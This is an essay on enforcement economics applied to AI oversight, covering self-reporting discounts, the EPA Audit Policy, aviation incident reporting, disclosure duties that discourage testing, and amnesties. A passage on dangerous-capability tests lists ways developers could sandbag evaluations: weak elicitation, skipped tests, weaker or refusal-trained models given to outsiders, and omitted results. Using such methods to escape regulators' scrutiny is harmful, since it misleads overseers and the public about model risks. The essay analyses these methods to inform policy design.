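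The mills report these figures themselves, so a fine might have led them to lie rather than pollute less. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more violations when an inspector was on site, as they might if they were under-reporting the rest of the time. They found no meaningful difference, even in the year after a fine. The check isn't conclusive, because inspectors had to discuss each visit with the mill's managers beforehand, and a mill could have cleaned up before the inspector came. But employees had a reason to report honestly, since they could go to prison for deliberately falsifying a report, while the company paid the fines for pollution.

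Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed the wider research in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* and concluded that enforcement significantly reduces emissions as well as violations. Fines are often a small part of what enforcement costs a company. According to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement*, EPA cases in fiscal year 2011 led to $168 million in fines and required companies to spend about $19 billion to control pollution.

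Later reviews are a little more cautious. Shimshack (2014), in *The Economics of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, called the subject understudied and controversial. *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance* concluded that inspections and penalties deter a good deal of pollution but can't fully explain how firms behave. Tighter standards can also reduce pollution. Slusarewicz and Karplus (2025), in *Changes in the Temporal Targeting of the U.S. National Ambient Air Quality*, estimated that American coal units cut sulphur dioxide in their peak hours by about a third after officials classified their counties under a new standard.

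The American mills and the Chinese power plants both reported their own pollution, so self-reporting alone can't explain why the results differ. The cost of compliance probably matters more. A penalty pushes a firm to reduce its pollution or hide it, whichever is cheaper, and the mills could comply cheaply. Only a little over 2 percent of them were in violation in an average month, and a mill could usually avoid a violation by maintaining its equipment or paying closer attention. Many Chinese plants in the key regions needed new equipment that they couldn't install in time.

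The law also made covering up expensive for the mills and relatively cheap for the power plants. The EU's AI Act resembles the Chinese rules in this respect. Under Article 99, a firm can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of its worldwide turnover for giving the authorities false information, and up to €15 million or 3 percent for breaching the main duties on high-risk systems. A provider that can't meet those duties in time therefore risks a smaller fine by lying than by admitting the breach, unless investigators prove both offences.

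### Chimneys and AI models

Raising the penalty for lying helps only if someone can prove the lie. Once sulphur dioxide leaves a plant, anyone with the right instrument can measure it without the owner's permission. But an AI model's capabilities become visible only when somebody gives the model a task, and the result depends heavily on how that person goes about it. A model that fails to break into a test network on its first attempt might succeed with better instructions, some hacking software and a hundred more tries.

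A test therefore establishes only a minimum for what a model can do, while a good sulphur reading shows roughly how much gas is there. Two honest testers can reach different conclusions about the same model. A Gujarat auditor who wanted to please a client had to invent a number, and an engineer could expose him a week later by taking the same sample. A company that wants its model to look harmless can choose an undemanding test and report the result accurately. Repeating that test would not expose the company, because the result would be the same.

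A regulator could make results comparable by specifying the tasks, the tools and the number of attempts. But then developers would know what the test contained, much as American counties knew the sampling dates, and could prepare for it. Keeping part of the test secret and changing it often would help, but would make results harder to compare from year to year.

Once a company sells access to a model, outsiders can run their own tests and publish the results. These tests are the closest thing AI regulators have to satellite monitoring, although the company can still change the model or limit what customers may do with it. Outsiders cannot run such tests on a model that stays inside the company.

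## Lower penalties for firms that report themselves

When a model fails inside the company that built it, the regulator usually learns of the failure only if the company or one of its employees reports it. A self-reporting discount is meant to encourage such reports by reducing the penalty for firms that disclose their own breaches before anyone else finds them. Unlike an amnesty, it has no closing date. But if the reduced penalty is too low, firms may take less care to obey the rule.

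### Setting the discount

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that a discount of the right size avoids this problem. Suppose a breach carries a 10 percent chance of a $50 million fine, so a firm that keeps quiet pays $5 million on average. The regulator offers to charge $4.9 million to any firm that reports itself. A firm that has already broken the rule saves $100,000 on average by reporting. For a firm that is still deciding whether to break the rule, the expected penalty barely changes. It would still expect to lose money on a breach that earned it $4 million and to profit from one that earned it $8 million.

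In general, if *p* is the detection probability, *s* the fine and *r* the penalty for those who report, an offender reports when

*r* ≤ *p* × *s*.

If *r* is higher than that, nobody reports. If it is much lower, breaking the rule becomes cheaper than it was before the discount.

Kaplow and Shavell proved that such a scheme saves money on enforcement. Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms break the rule, and each inspection costs $100,000. Without the discount, the regulator inspects 100 firms for $10 million and catches about 20 offenders. With it, all 200 offenders report, and the regulator inspects a tenth of the remaining 800 firms for $8 million. In theory those 800 are all innocent, but the regulator has to keep inspecting them because offenders report only if they fear inspection. The discount also removes risk, since a firm that dislikes gambling would rather pay $4.9 million for certain than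 face a small chance of losing $50 million. The main gain for oversight is that the regulator learns of 200 breaches instead of about 20.

Arun Malik pointed out in 1993 that self-reporting lets a regulator audit less often but requires it to impose penalties more often. In the example, it collects 200 penalties instead of 20. The $2 million it saves on inspections covers the extra work only if each penalty costs less than about $11,000 to process.

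A firm might also confess to a small breach to draw attention away from a large one. In the 1991 working-paper version of their article, Kaplow and Shavell addressed this by having the regulator keep inspecting firms that admit to little. Suppose a firm that reports itself pays $5 million for the worst breach and $1 million for a minor one. The regulator should then inspect 10 percent of the firms that report nothing, 8.2 percent of those that report a minor breach, and none of those that admit the worst. A firm that has committed the worst breach but admits only the minor one pays $1 million, plus an 8.2 percent chance of another $49 million. This averages about $5 million, so the firm gains nothing by understating its breach.

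### When the firm must also fix the problem

Most schemes require a firm that reports a breach to correct it. The economist Robert Innes showed in 1999 that this requirement can make self-reporting worthwhile even if reporting saves nothing on inspections. Stafford (2005) explains in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* that firms that report always clean up, while firms that stay silent clean up only if they are caught. If the 200 offenders in the example each had a leaking tank, the discount would lead them to repair all 200 tanks instead of about 20.

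But repairs cost the firm money, so the discount has to be larger. If the repair costs $2 million, a firm that stays silent faces a 10 percent chance of paying $52 million, or $5.2 million on average. It will report only if the penalty for doing so is below $3.2 million. If the repair costs more than about $5.6 million, the firm stays silent even if the regulator waives the whole penalty. Stafford similarly argues that a firm that broke a rule to avoid the cost of complying is unlikely to report itself if it then has to pay that cost.

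A discount therefore can't do much about AI systems that firms hide to escape a continuing burden. The firm in the earlier example hid its system to avoid the $11 million cost of being seen by regulators, and it would have to bear that cost if it reported itself, however small the penalty. A discount works better for mistakes that a firm can correct cheaply, such as a missed filing or a safety failure its engineers have already fixed.

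For breaches of that kind, Innes found another advantage in 2001. Firms that plan to report don't need to spend money on hiding. When the penalty in the earlier example doubled to $100 million, the firm spent $5 million on secrecy and still expected to pay $3 million in penalties. It would rather report and pay a guaranteed penalty of just under $8 million. A regulator that offers a discount can therefore raise its fines with less risk that offenders will hide more.

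### The EPA's Audit Policy

The best-studied discount is the Audit Policy, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced in *Incentives for Self-Policing* (1995) and revised in 2000. American environmental fines usually have two parts. One reflects the gravity of the violation, and the other takes back what the firm gained by breaking the rule, such as the money it saved by not treating its waste. The EPA waives all of the gravity part for a firm that meets nine conditions, and 75 percent of it for a firm that meets all but the first. In either case, it can still collect the economic gain. It also does not recommend criminal prosecution if the firm acted in good faith.

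To get the full discount, the firm must find the violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme, not through a check the law already required. It must report the violation in writing within 21 days, and before a regulator would probably have found it anyway. It normally has 60 days from discovery to fix the problem, and must also cooperate with the agency and take steps to prevent a recurrence. The policy excludes repeat violations, violations that caused serious harm or imminent danger, and breaches of a court or agency order.

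The policy was still in force in 2026. Its text has not changed since 2000, though the agency updated its guidance in 2021, according to JD Supra's *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses*. Nearly 28,000 facilities reported violations between 1995 and 2020, and, according to EHS Daily Advisor, the agency refused a discount fewer than a dozen times because of serious harm or danger. Since 2015 firms have reported through an online portal. For some violations of chemical emergency planning rules, the portal closes the case automatically without a fine, according to the National Law Review, and officials spot-check the reports. Automatic closure means each case takes very little work to process, which largely answers Malik's concern.

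### Mostly minor breaches

The number of reports is a poor measure of their importance. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared about 3,400 violations that firms disclosed under the policy between 1994 and 1999 with those the agency found by its usual methods.

| | Disclosed under the Audit Policy | Found by usual enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Share that concerned reporting or record-keeping | 91.5% | 17.0% |
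| Average fine per violation, before any discount | $5,674 | $17,800 |

(The $17,800 is for cases that the agency decided itself. In cases that went to court, the average was about $527,000.)

A few large companies account for many of the disclosures. The telephone company GTE, for example, admitted 511 failures to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. But when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only one violation from each case, reporting failures still made up more than 70 percent of the disclosures. The pattern seems to have lasted. According to Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018), firms made about 545 disclosures a year through the portal, and over half concerned emergency planning and related duties.

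Pfaff and Sanchirico's most convincing explanation is the way the agency calculates the discount. A firm that reports still owes its economic gain, so reporting saves money only if the gravity part makes up a larger share of the fine than the chance of escaping detection. If the chance of detection is 10 percent, that share has to exceed 90 percent. GTE had saved only $52,264 by not filing its notices, while the gravity part of its fine was $2.38 million, or 98 percent of the total. A firm that has put off buying a $20 million filter would have to give up a large gain, so it has much less reason to report.

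Lawsuits may also discourage firms from disclosing serious violations. Many American environmental laws let private citizens sue polluters. A firm that corrects and discloses a missed report generally has little to fear from such suits, but a firm that admits an illegal discharge may be giving its neighbours evidence for a claim. Pfaff and Sanchirico also suggest that some firms disclose trivial violations as a "red herring", to make officials less interested in looking for serious ones. They had no direct evidence of this, and their conversations with agency staff were inconclusive.

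Regulators may still learn a lot from minor breaches of environmental law. More than half of the disclosed violations were failures to notify authorities of potential chemical risks, and a fire brigade would want to know that a burning building contains acid before arriving. Failing to enter an AI system in a register is also only a paperwork offence, but it could leave the regulator unaware that the system exists. Lower penalties that lead firms to report only such offences could therefore improve oversight considerably, provided the firms have little to lose once their systems are registered.

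### Inspections before and after a report

Firms seem to report themselves mainly when they think regulators are watching. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) found that American facilities covered by the Clean Air Act were more likely to report violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, and if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, found much the same among about 631,000 facilities that handle hazardous waste. Facilities inspected often were more likely to disclose, and those not inspected for five years were less likely. State laws that granted immunity from fines increased disclosure, but laws that only kept audit documents out of court had no clear effect.

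In 2001, only five in 10,000 hazardous-waste sites disclosed any violations. Regulators inspected only 3 percent of sites, yet caught about one in 100 of all sites breaking the rules.

These findings suggest that a discount is least useful where oversight is weakest. Suppose three firms have committed the same breach, which carries a fine of $50 million, and their chances of being caught are 3, 10 and 20 percent. A reporting penalty of $4.9 million would lead the last two to report, because their expected fines are higher. To get the first firm to report as well, the regulator would have to charge less than $1.5 million. But then the firm with a 20 percent chance of being caught could break the rule and pay less than $1.5 million, compared with an expected $10 million without the discount.

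Firms that disclose may also get fewer inspections afterwards, although the EPA has never promised this. Stafford estimated that a disclosure in 2001 cut a site's chance of inspection in 2002 by four-fifths on average. For a typical site with a recent violation, the chance fell from about 15 percent to less than 0.1 percent. If regulators do inspect these firms less, a firm could admit a trivial violation and then commit a serious one with little risk of inspection. In the earlier example, the regulator should inspect 8.2 percent of firms that admit only a minor breach. If it inspected 2 percent instead, a firm could commit the worst breach, admit only the minor one, and expect to pay about $2 million in all instead of $5 million.

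The real effect is probably smaller than Stafford's estimate, which rests on 325 sites that disclosed and one year of later inspections. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, also found that regulators shifted enforcement away from firms that disclosed. For their first estimates, from 2008, they compared 688 facilities that had disclosed with others in the same industry with the same recent record, following them for up to five years. Inspections fell by 17 percent after a disclosure. Facilities with clean records received the reduction, whereas Stafford had found the largest reward for those with poor records. The two studies cover different laws, which may explain part of the disagreement.

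Toffel and Short also found that firms that reported themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. In the 2008 estimates, accidental and other unusual releases of toxic chemicals fell by 20 percent. Facilities with clean records again accounted for most of the change, and those with recent violations showed no clear improvement. If so, regulators were relaxing their checks on the firms that deserved it. But the facilities report these releases themselves, and a company that decides to audit itself might have improved anyway.

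Continued checks seem to matter for firms that have promised to police themselves. *Virtue or Else*, a Stanford Social Innovation Review article on Short and Toffel's later work, concludes that being watched does more than the threat of punishment to make firms keep such promises.

### Near misses in aviation

Pilots report their own mistakes far more readily than factories do. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and narrowly missed a hill. The airline warned its own pilots, but crews at other airlines didn't hear of the danger. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the hill, killing all 92 people on board.

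The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots, set up a scheme for reporting safety incidents in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could ground them, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports. NASA removes the names before it shares a report and sends the pilot a dated slip as proof of filing. If the FAA later pursues the same incident, a pilot who reported it within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension, provided the mistake was inadvertent and the pilot had committed no other violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, including many from air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

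Pilots gain little by keeping quiet about an error. Flying at the wrong altitude earns them nothing, and a co-pilot, a controller or a radar record may already have revealed it. Reporting it takes a few minutes and doesn't require them to give anything up. A company that reports a failure in its AI model may have to delay a product or defend a lawsuit, so the same promise of confidentiality gives it less reason to report.

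The FAA's waiver applies even if the agency already knows about the incident, unlike the EPA's policy. The FAA's approach makes sense when the purpose is to learn why mistakes happen, because radar can show that an aircraft strayed but not that its crew misread a chart. It would make less sense for a firm that conceals an AI system for profit, since the firm could wait until an investigation was close and then report itself to get the lower penalty.

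Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many pilots stayed silent. In 2004 congressional auditors found that neither the FAA nor NASA had a national programme for measuring how well the scheme worked. The evidence that it prevents accidents is mostly individual hazards that reports revealed.

### AI incident reports

No AI incident scheme yet guarantees a lower penalty for firms that report themselves. California's SB 53 keeps incident reports from the public, but the state may share them with other state agencies and the federal government. The law also doesn't guarantee a lower penalty to a developer that admits it missed the reporting deadline. Any discount would be worth little anyway, because the maximum fine is $1 million and delaying a major product by a week could easily cost more.

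Article 99 of the EU's AI Act requires authorities to consider, when setting a fine, whether the firm itself notified them of the infringement, but it doesn't specify how much this should reduce the fine. A firm facing a possible fine of €30 million and a 10 percent chance of being caught would need to expect a reduction of about 90 percent for reporting to be cheaper. Authorities could publish a scale of reductions that large without amending the Act, but firms would also need to believe they had a real chance of being caught.

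The Act gives firmer protection to companies that join a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which they develop or test a system under official supervision. If they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, they can't be fined under the Act, or under other laws if the authorities responsible for those laws helped supervise the project. Injured people can still sue them. The sandbox gives companies some of the assurance that polluters lack under the EPA's policy, but only for systems they have already chosen to show the regulator.

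American law on cyberattacks shows how a legislature could protect reports more widely. In a 2022 act, Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks to the federal cybersecurity agency. With limited exceptions, federal, state and local authorities may not use information they obtain solely from such a report to take enforcement action against the operator. Private parties can't use the report as evidence in court either, although they can still sue over the attack. An AI law could copy these provisions and limit them to facts the authorities did not already have.

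Some proposals rely more on anonymity. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, discuss India, which has no general AI law. They say that telecoms operators are often reluctant to disclose AI failures for commercial and reputational reasons, and that public databases of AI incidents miss many cases because no law requires firms to contribute. They recommend requiring firms to report high-risk failures and giving them incentives to share information and anonymised data. Anonymity would protect operators less than it protects pilots, because a handful of companies serve nearly all of India's mobile customers, and a competitor could often guess which one had failed. The same is true of the few companies that build frontier models.

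An engineer at one of those companies is more like a pilot. She may personally gain little from hiding a failure, and she could report it confidentially to an outside body without revealing her name to her employer. But she may own shares that would lose value if the failure became public, and if only five people witnessed the incident, a detailed account could identify her even without her name.

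## When a test result creates a legal duty

A self-reporting discount can only influence firms that know they have something to report. A developer that never checks whether its AI model could help someone make a biological weapon has no result to disclose and can truthfully tell a regulator that it knows of no danger.

A firm that skips a test isn't concealing anything, because it has no result to withhold. It leaves no record of a bad result for an inspector to seize and no employees who can talk about one. Unless a rule required the test, it has broken no law. Skipping the test may also be worse than hiding the result, since a firm that knows about a fault can at least fix it quietly.

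### Why silence looks like bad news

In theory, a firm that already knows the facts finds it hard to hide them. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a monopolist selling closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can reveal as little as it likes but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers conclude there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have put seven on the label and charged more. If there is no label, they assume the box is empty. The seller foresees this, so it discloses the exact number.

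In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached a similar result for what he called persuasion games, and suggested a regulated firm and its regulator as one example. If communication costs nothing and the regulator can tell when the firm is withholding information, the regulator assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the firm's best response is to disclose everything.

Both results hold only if the other side knows that the firm is informed. If some sellers had never looked inside their boxes, a missing label could mean an empty box or an unopened one, and buyers would pay something in between.

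### Why a duty to disclose can mean fewer tests

Suppose buyers will pay $100 for a product that a test has shown to be safe and $60 for one they know to be risky. Half of all products are safe, so they will pay $80 for one they know is untested. Disclosure is voluntary, and half of the sellers test and publish only good results. Two-thirds of the silent sellers haven't tested and one-third are hiding a bad result, so buyers offer them about $73. A seller who tests has an even chance of getting $100 or $73, or about $87 on average. The test is therefore worth about $13 to the seller.

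If the law makes sellers disclose whatever they find, and they obey, buyers can conclude only that a silent seller hasn't tested, so they pay that seller $80. A seller who tests has an even chance of getting $100 or $60, which also averages $80, so no seller will pay for a test.

Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010) develops a fuller model in which tests keep some value under a disclosure duty, because a firm that knows its product's risk can set a better price. Firms still test less than they would under voluntary disclosure, because they can't hide a bad result and buyers no longer suspect untested firms of hiding one. Matthews and Postlewaite's *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) had found that when tests cost nothing, a seller tests and discloses the results if disclosure is voluntary, but may not if it is mandatory.

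Polinsky and Shavell concluded that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. But the advantage they found for voluntary disclosure comes from sellers revealing favorable test results. In the example, buyers learn that a quarter of the products are safe, while the sellers of another quarter know their products are risky and don't disclose it. A regulator looking for dangerous AI models mainly needs the unfavorable results. Voluntary disclosure helps with that only if a firm fixes the danger it discovers or someone inside the firm reports it.

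More testing isn't always worthwhile, either. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) distinguished information that only reveals a thing's value in advance from information that can increase that value. In his model, voluntary disclosure leads to too much investigation, and mandatory disclosure is better for sellers. In the example above, testing only moves money between sellers, whose average price is $80 under both rules. A safety test is more useful when it leads a developer to repair its model.

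Stricter enforcement of a disclosure duty can make firms even less willing to test. In *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018) modelled a firm, such as a drug company, that can run a trial and hide a bad result, but pays a fine if an agency finds out. Under stricter enforcement, the firm hides fewer results but also looks for less information, partly because good inspection reassures the public about every firm with a clean record, including those that never ran a trial. The best policy in the model may therefore leave some results hidden and set the fine below the maximum.

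Making firms pay for the harm they cause could restore some of the incentive to test. Polinsky and Shavell found that the two disclosure rules have the same effect if a firm must compensate its customers for all harm, however careful it was, because customers then no longer care about the test result. The firm still wants to know the risk to set its price. But no AI developer could pay for a large enough catastrophe, so liability works better for ordinary harms.

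### A test with a $20 million consequence

A bad test result can lower the price of an AI developer's model, and it can also legally oblige the developer to add safeguards, report to a regulator or delay a release. Suppose a test costs $1 million, a bad result triggers a duty that costs $20 million, and 30 percent of models get a bad result. Testing then costs an average of $1 million + 0.3 × $20 million = $7 million. If knowing the result is worth $3 million to the developer, perhaps because it can fix faults before customers find them, the developer will test if there is no such duty and won't if there is.

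In general, a developer that is free to choose will test when

*v* > *t* + *b* × *D*,

where *v* is the value of knowing the result, *t* is the cost of the test, *b* is the chance of a bad result and *D* is the cost of the duty. With the other figures unchanged, the developer goes on testing as long as the duty costs less than about $6.7 million.

Developers with the most dangerous models have the strongest reason not to test them. A developer that expects a 5 percent chance of a bad result faces an average cost of $2 million from testing and goes ahead, while one that expects a 60 percent chance faces $13 million and doesn't test. The regulator therefore gets test results mostly for models that were probably safe anyway.

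If the law makes testing compulsory, the regulator can easily see when a test report is missing. The thorough test leaves the developer $4 million worse off than no test, so a guaranteed penalty of slightly more than $4 million for not testing would make it test. But a developer that designs its own test can choose an easy one. Suppose a weak test costs $0.5 million, catches a third of the dangerous models and gives the developer no useful information. It costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 20 = $2.5 million on average, so the developer prefers it to the thorough test.

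The table shows what happens with 100 such developers, each with one model, if 30 of the models are dangerous and developers report honestly whenever the law requires it.

| Rule | Test that developers run | Dangerous models they find | Dangerous models the regulator learns of |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty after a bad result | Thorough | 30 | Only those that developers volunteer |
| Duty after a bad result, testing optional | None | 0 | 0 |
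| Same duty, developers must test but design the test | Weak | 10 | 10 |
| Same duty, developers must run the regulator's test | Thorough | 30 | 30 |

When testing is optional, a legal duty that depends on a test result protects nobody, because no developer ever triggers it. It also stops developers from finding 30 dangerous models they might have fixed.

A regulator could instead treat every untested model as dangerous, much as Milgrom's regulator assumes the worst about missing information. A developer that didn't test would then certainly face the $20 million duty, so it would test. But it would still choose the weak test unless the regulator set a standard.

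### Audits as evidence for prosecutors

Companies faced the same choice over environmental audits. The Coors Brewing Company discovered during a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. After Coors disclosed this, the state sought more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, point out that officials would never have known about the violations without the company's investigation. One commentator at the time warned that a self-audit could become a "prosecutorial road map".

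A large company often can't tell whether it is complying unless it checks. Occidental Petroleum estimated that it had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at four sites in Texas.

Pfaff and Sanchirico give an example in which the regulator catches 30 percent of violators that have audited themselves but only 15 percent of those that haven't, because audits leave behind documents and well-informed employees. If both pay the same fine, an audit doubles the expected fine for any problem the firm decides not to fix. They propose larger fines for firms that haven't audited. For a violation that does $1 million of harm, a fine of about $3.3 million for firms that audited and $6.7 million for firms that didn't would make the expected fine $1 million in both cases, so a firm would gain nothing by not auditing.

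Regulators rarely know how hard a firm looked for violations, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest relying on clues, such as how the violation came to light. In their example, inspectors find a revealing document in 70 percent of cases against firms that audited and in 20 percent of other cases. Charging one and a third times the harm when inspectors find such a document, and eight times the harm when they don't, would give both kinds of firm the same expected fine. Criminal enforcement does nearly the opposite, punishing a firm more if it knew about a violation and did nothing. The lower fine would also be hard to defend to people living near a factory if its managers had documented that it was poisoning them.

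By 2000, 21 American states had adopted a simpler remedy by passing laws that kept environmental audit documents out of court. Some also offered immunity for harms that a firm found and corrected. The EPA opposed these privileges because they invited secrecy, and instead offered reduced penalties for disclosure. Industry thought the EPA's offer was too weak, and members of Congress repeatedly introduced bills with wider protection. The legal scholar Dana, whom Pfaff and Sanchirico cite, objected in 1996 that immunity would weaken firms' incentive to prevent violations.

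The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. In 2005 Stafford found evidence that the EPA's policy and state audit policies had improved compliance at hazardous-waste facilities, which counts somewhat against Dana's objection. But her 2007 study of disclosures found no clear effect from laws that only kept documents out of court. Those laws could still have led firms to audit more and fix problems quietly, which disclosure figures wouldn't show.

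### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Some duties on AI developers already depend on what they choose to investigate. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that does fewer assessments has less to report. The law limits this by requiring developers to publish a framework for assessing such risks and penalising those that don't follow it. But developers write their own frameworks, so they can promise fewer or easier tests.

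*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways a company could "sandbag" a dangerous-capability test, though it doesn't claim any company has done so. The company could make little effort to draw out the capability, skip relevant tests, give outsiders a weaker model or one trained to refuse, or leave out key results. An employee or a second test could expose a weaker model or a missing result. It is much harder to show that a company should have put 20 engineers on a test instead of two, unless a rule specifies how much effort is enough. The list also includes removing the capability from the model, which would be a real improvement if the capability didn't return.

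Developers can also choose tests that reveal little even when the model passes. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) found in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* that when sellers choose the test, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. If a developer announces only that its model fell below a danger threshold, outsiders can't tell how close it came to that threshold.

Large developers can't easily keep quiet about everything, because customers know these companies test their models. If a company had always published its test results on biological weapons and then left them out for its newest model, people would reasonably suspect that the results were bad, as Grossman's theory predicts. People can't draw that conclusion if they don't know the model exists.

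Companies also had reasons to avoid recording dangers long before AI rules existed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes published legal advice that an engineer's email about a design fault could later implicate the company in a lawsuit. The paper argues that governments should require developers to assess and document risks whatever the results, even if it is too early to limit what they may build.

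Such a requirement would stop developers from declining to test, but they may fear that the records will justify stricter limits later. The paper acknowledges that this could happen and argues that a democracy should be free to act on evidence. That is a good answer to the charge of overreach, but developers would still have a reason to choose weak tests.

### Less testing and later reports

AI developers cut back some testing and publication in 2025, though probably not because of legal duties. The Financial Times reported in April that competition had led OpenAI to give staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a safety document for it about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying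 it wasn't a frontier model.

SB 53 wasn't yet law, and no general American rule imposed a burdensome duty after a bad test result. A race to release products explains these cases better. But the companies had promised extra safeguards for dangerous models in their own safety policies, so they may have acted partly to avoid bad results.

Federal investigators have since taken more interest in companies' internal records. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the investigation came amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents. The subpoenas could lead lawyers to advise engineers to write less down, but they don't show that this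 has happened. They could also lead companies to test more, so that they can show they were careful.

A developer that publishes less may have run fewer tests, or it may be withholding the results, possibly for a good reason. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers may be reluctant to share results that point to weak safeguards, but also warns that details of safeguards could expose vulnerabilities. Regulators could learn more by asking each company how many staff hours and how much computing power it used for dangerous-capability tests before and after a new duty took effect.

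### Testing by outsiders

If outsiders run the tests, a developer can't stay ignorant by choosing not to test. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a government with perfect control over how firms gather information should make them disclose all of it. But regulators don't know enough to require every useful test. American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers to test for fire resistance but not toxic smoke. An AI law could similarly require developers to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks but miss a danger that only the developer suspects.

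Outside testers also need access to the model and the developer's permission, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour to protect people who test models in good faith. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes protecting these testers from lawsuits and account suspensions, provided they follow agreed rules and don't misuse sensitive information. Developers could promise much of this without a new law.

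A safe harbour does little to help someone test a model that a company hasn't released. The company would have to provide the model, preferably in a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, and explain how to get the best performance from it. A law could compel access, but a company that fears the result has little reason to assign its best engineers to help.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers may be more willing to host outside assessors if publication of the results is limited. A law could similarly give the regulator the full results while keeping them from competitors and out of private lawsuits. The regulator would lose no information, but injured people would find it harder to prove their case.

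Compulsory outside testing also makes it more expensive for firms to declare their systems, which can lead them to hide the systems. Suppose a firm would spend $7 million if it declared a system and $8 million if it hid it. The firm declares the system. If outside testing adds $2 million in fees and delay, declaring costs $9 million, so the firm hides the system and nobody outside tests it. The government could pay the testers from a central fund, as researchers did for factory auditors in Gujarat, but the firm would still bear the cost of the delay.

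## Amnesties for past concealment

A firm that has hidden an AI system has an extra reason to keep hiding it, because registering the system now could bring a penalty for not registering it earlier. An amnesty is a time-limited offer to waive or reduce such penalties for firms that disclose what they concealed. Governments have mostly used amnesties to recover unpaid tax, and their experience suggests that forgiveness alone persuades few people to come forward.

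An amnesty covers only past breaches, whereas a firm can take a self-reporting discount into account before breaking a rule. Tax researchers, however, often apply the word "amnesty" to permanent schemes. Exempting systems that predate a rule also differs from an amnesty, because their owners have broken no rule and may never have to disclose anything. The AI Act exempts most high-risk systems that are already on the market when its requirements take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A government can also legalise a past practice, as New Orleans tried to do with its police force's live facial recognition, without finding out much about what happened.

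### Why a free amnesty can fail

In the earlier example, hiding a system costs a firm $8 million and being seen by regulators costs it $11 million. Even if the government waived every past penalty at no charge, coming forward would still cost the firm $11 million, so it would stay hidden, just as it would under a self-reporting discount.

Now suppose that cloud providers will soon have to tell the regulator which firms run such systems, which will raise the cost of hiding to 13. The firm would now prefer to be registered, but if it confesses without an amnesty it risks the full penalty of 50. An amnesty removes that obstacle. The firm joins when

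*cost of being seen + entry charge < future cost of hiding*,

so it will accept any entry charge below 2.

| Situation | Cost of staying hidden | Cost of coming forward | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection unchanged, free amnesty | 8 | 11 | Stays hidden |
| Detection about to rise, no amnesty | 13 | 50 or more | Stays hidden |
| Detection about to rise, entry charge of 1 | 13 | 12 | Comes forward |
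| Detection about to rise, entry charge of 3 | 13 | 14 | Stays hidden |

Economists faced the same problem with tax amnesties. In Allingham and Sandmo's model, someone who found evasion worthwhile last year still does this year unless something has changed, so nobody would accept an amnesty. In 1991 Malik and Schwab suggested that people don't know in advance how much evading tax will bother them, and that some accept an amnesty because their conscience troubles them more than they expected (Langenmayr, *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes*, 2015). A company might accept one after a change of chief executive.

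Norway's experience suggests the risk of detection matters much more than generous terms. Norwegians who volunteer information about hidden wealth pay up to ten years of back tax but no penalty, and face no criminal charges. Those the tax office catches can owe an extra 60 percent of the evaded tax and, in the worst cases, go to prison. Yet hardly anyone used the scheme before 2008, according to *Tax evasion and tax avoidance* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues, 2022). Norway then signed agreements that let it request bank data from tax havens such as Jersey, Luxembourg and Switzerland. About 1,500 people came forward between 2008 and 2016, with a second wave after governments agreed in late 2013 to exchange bank data automatically.

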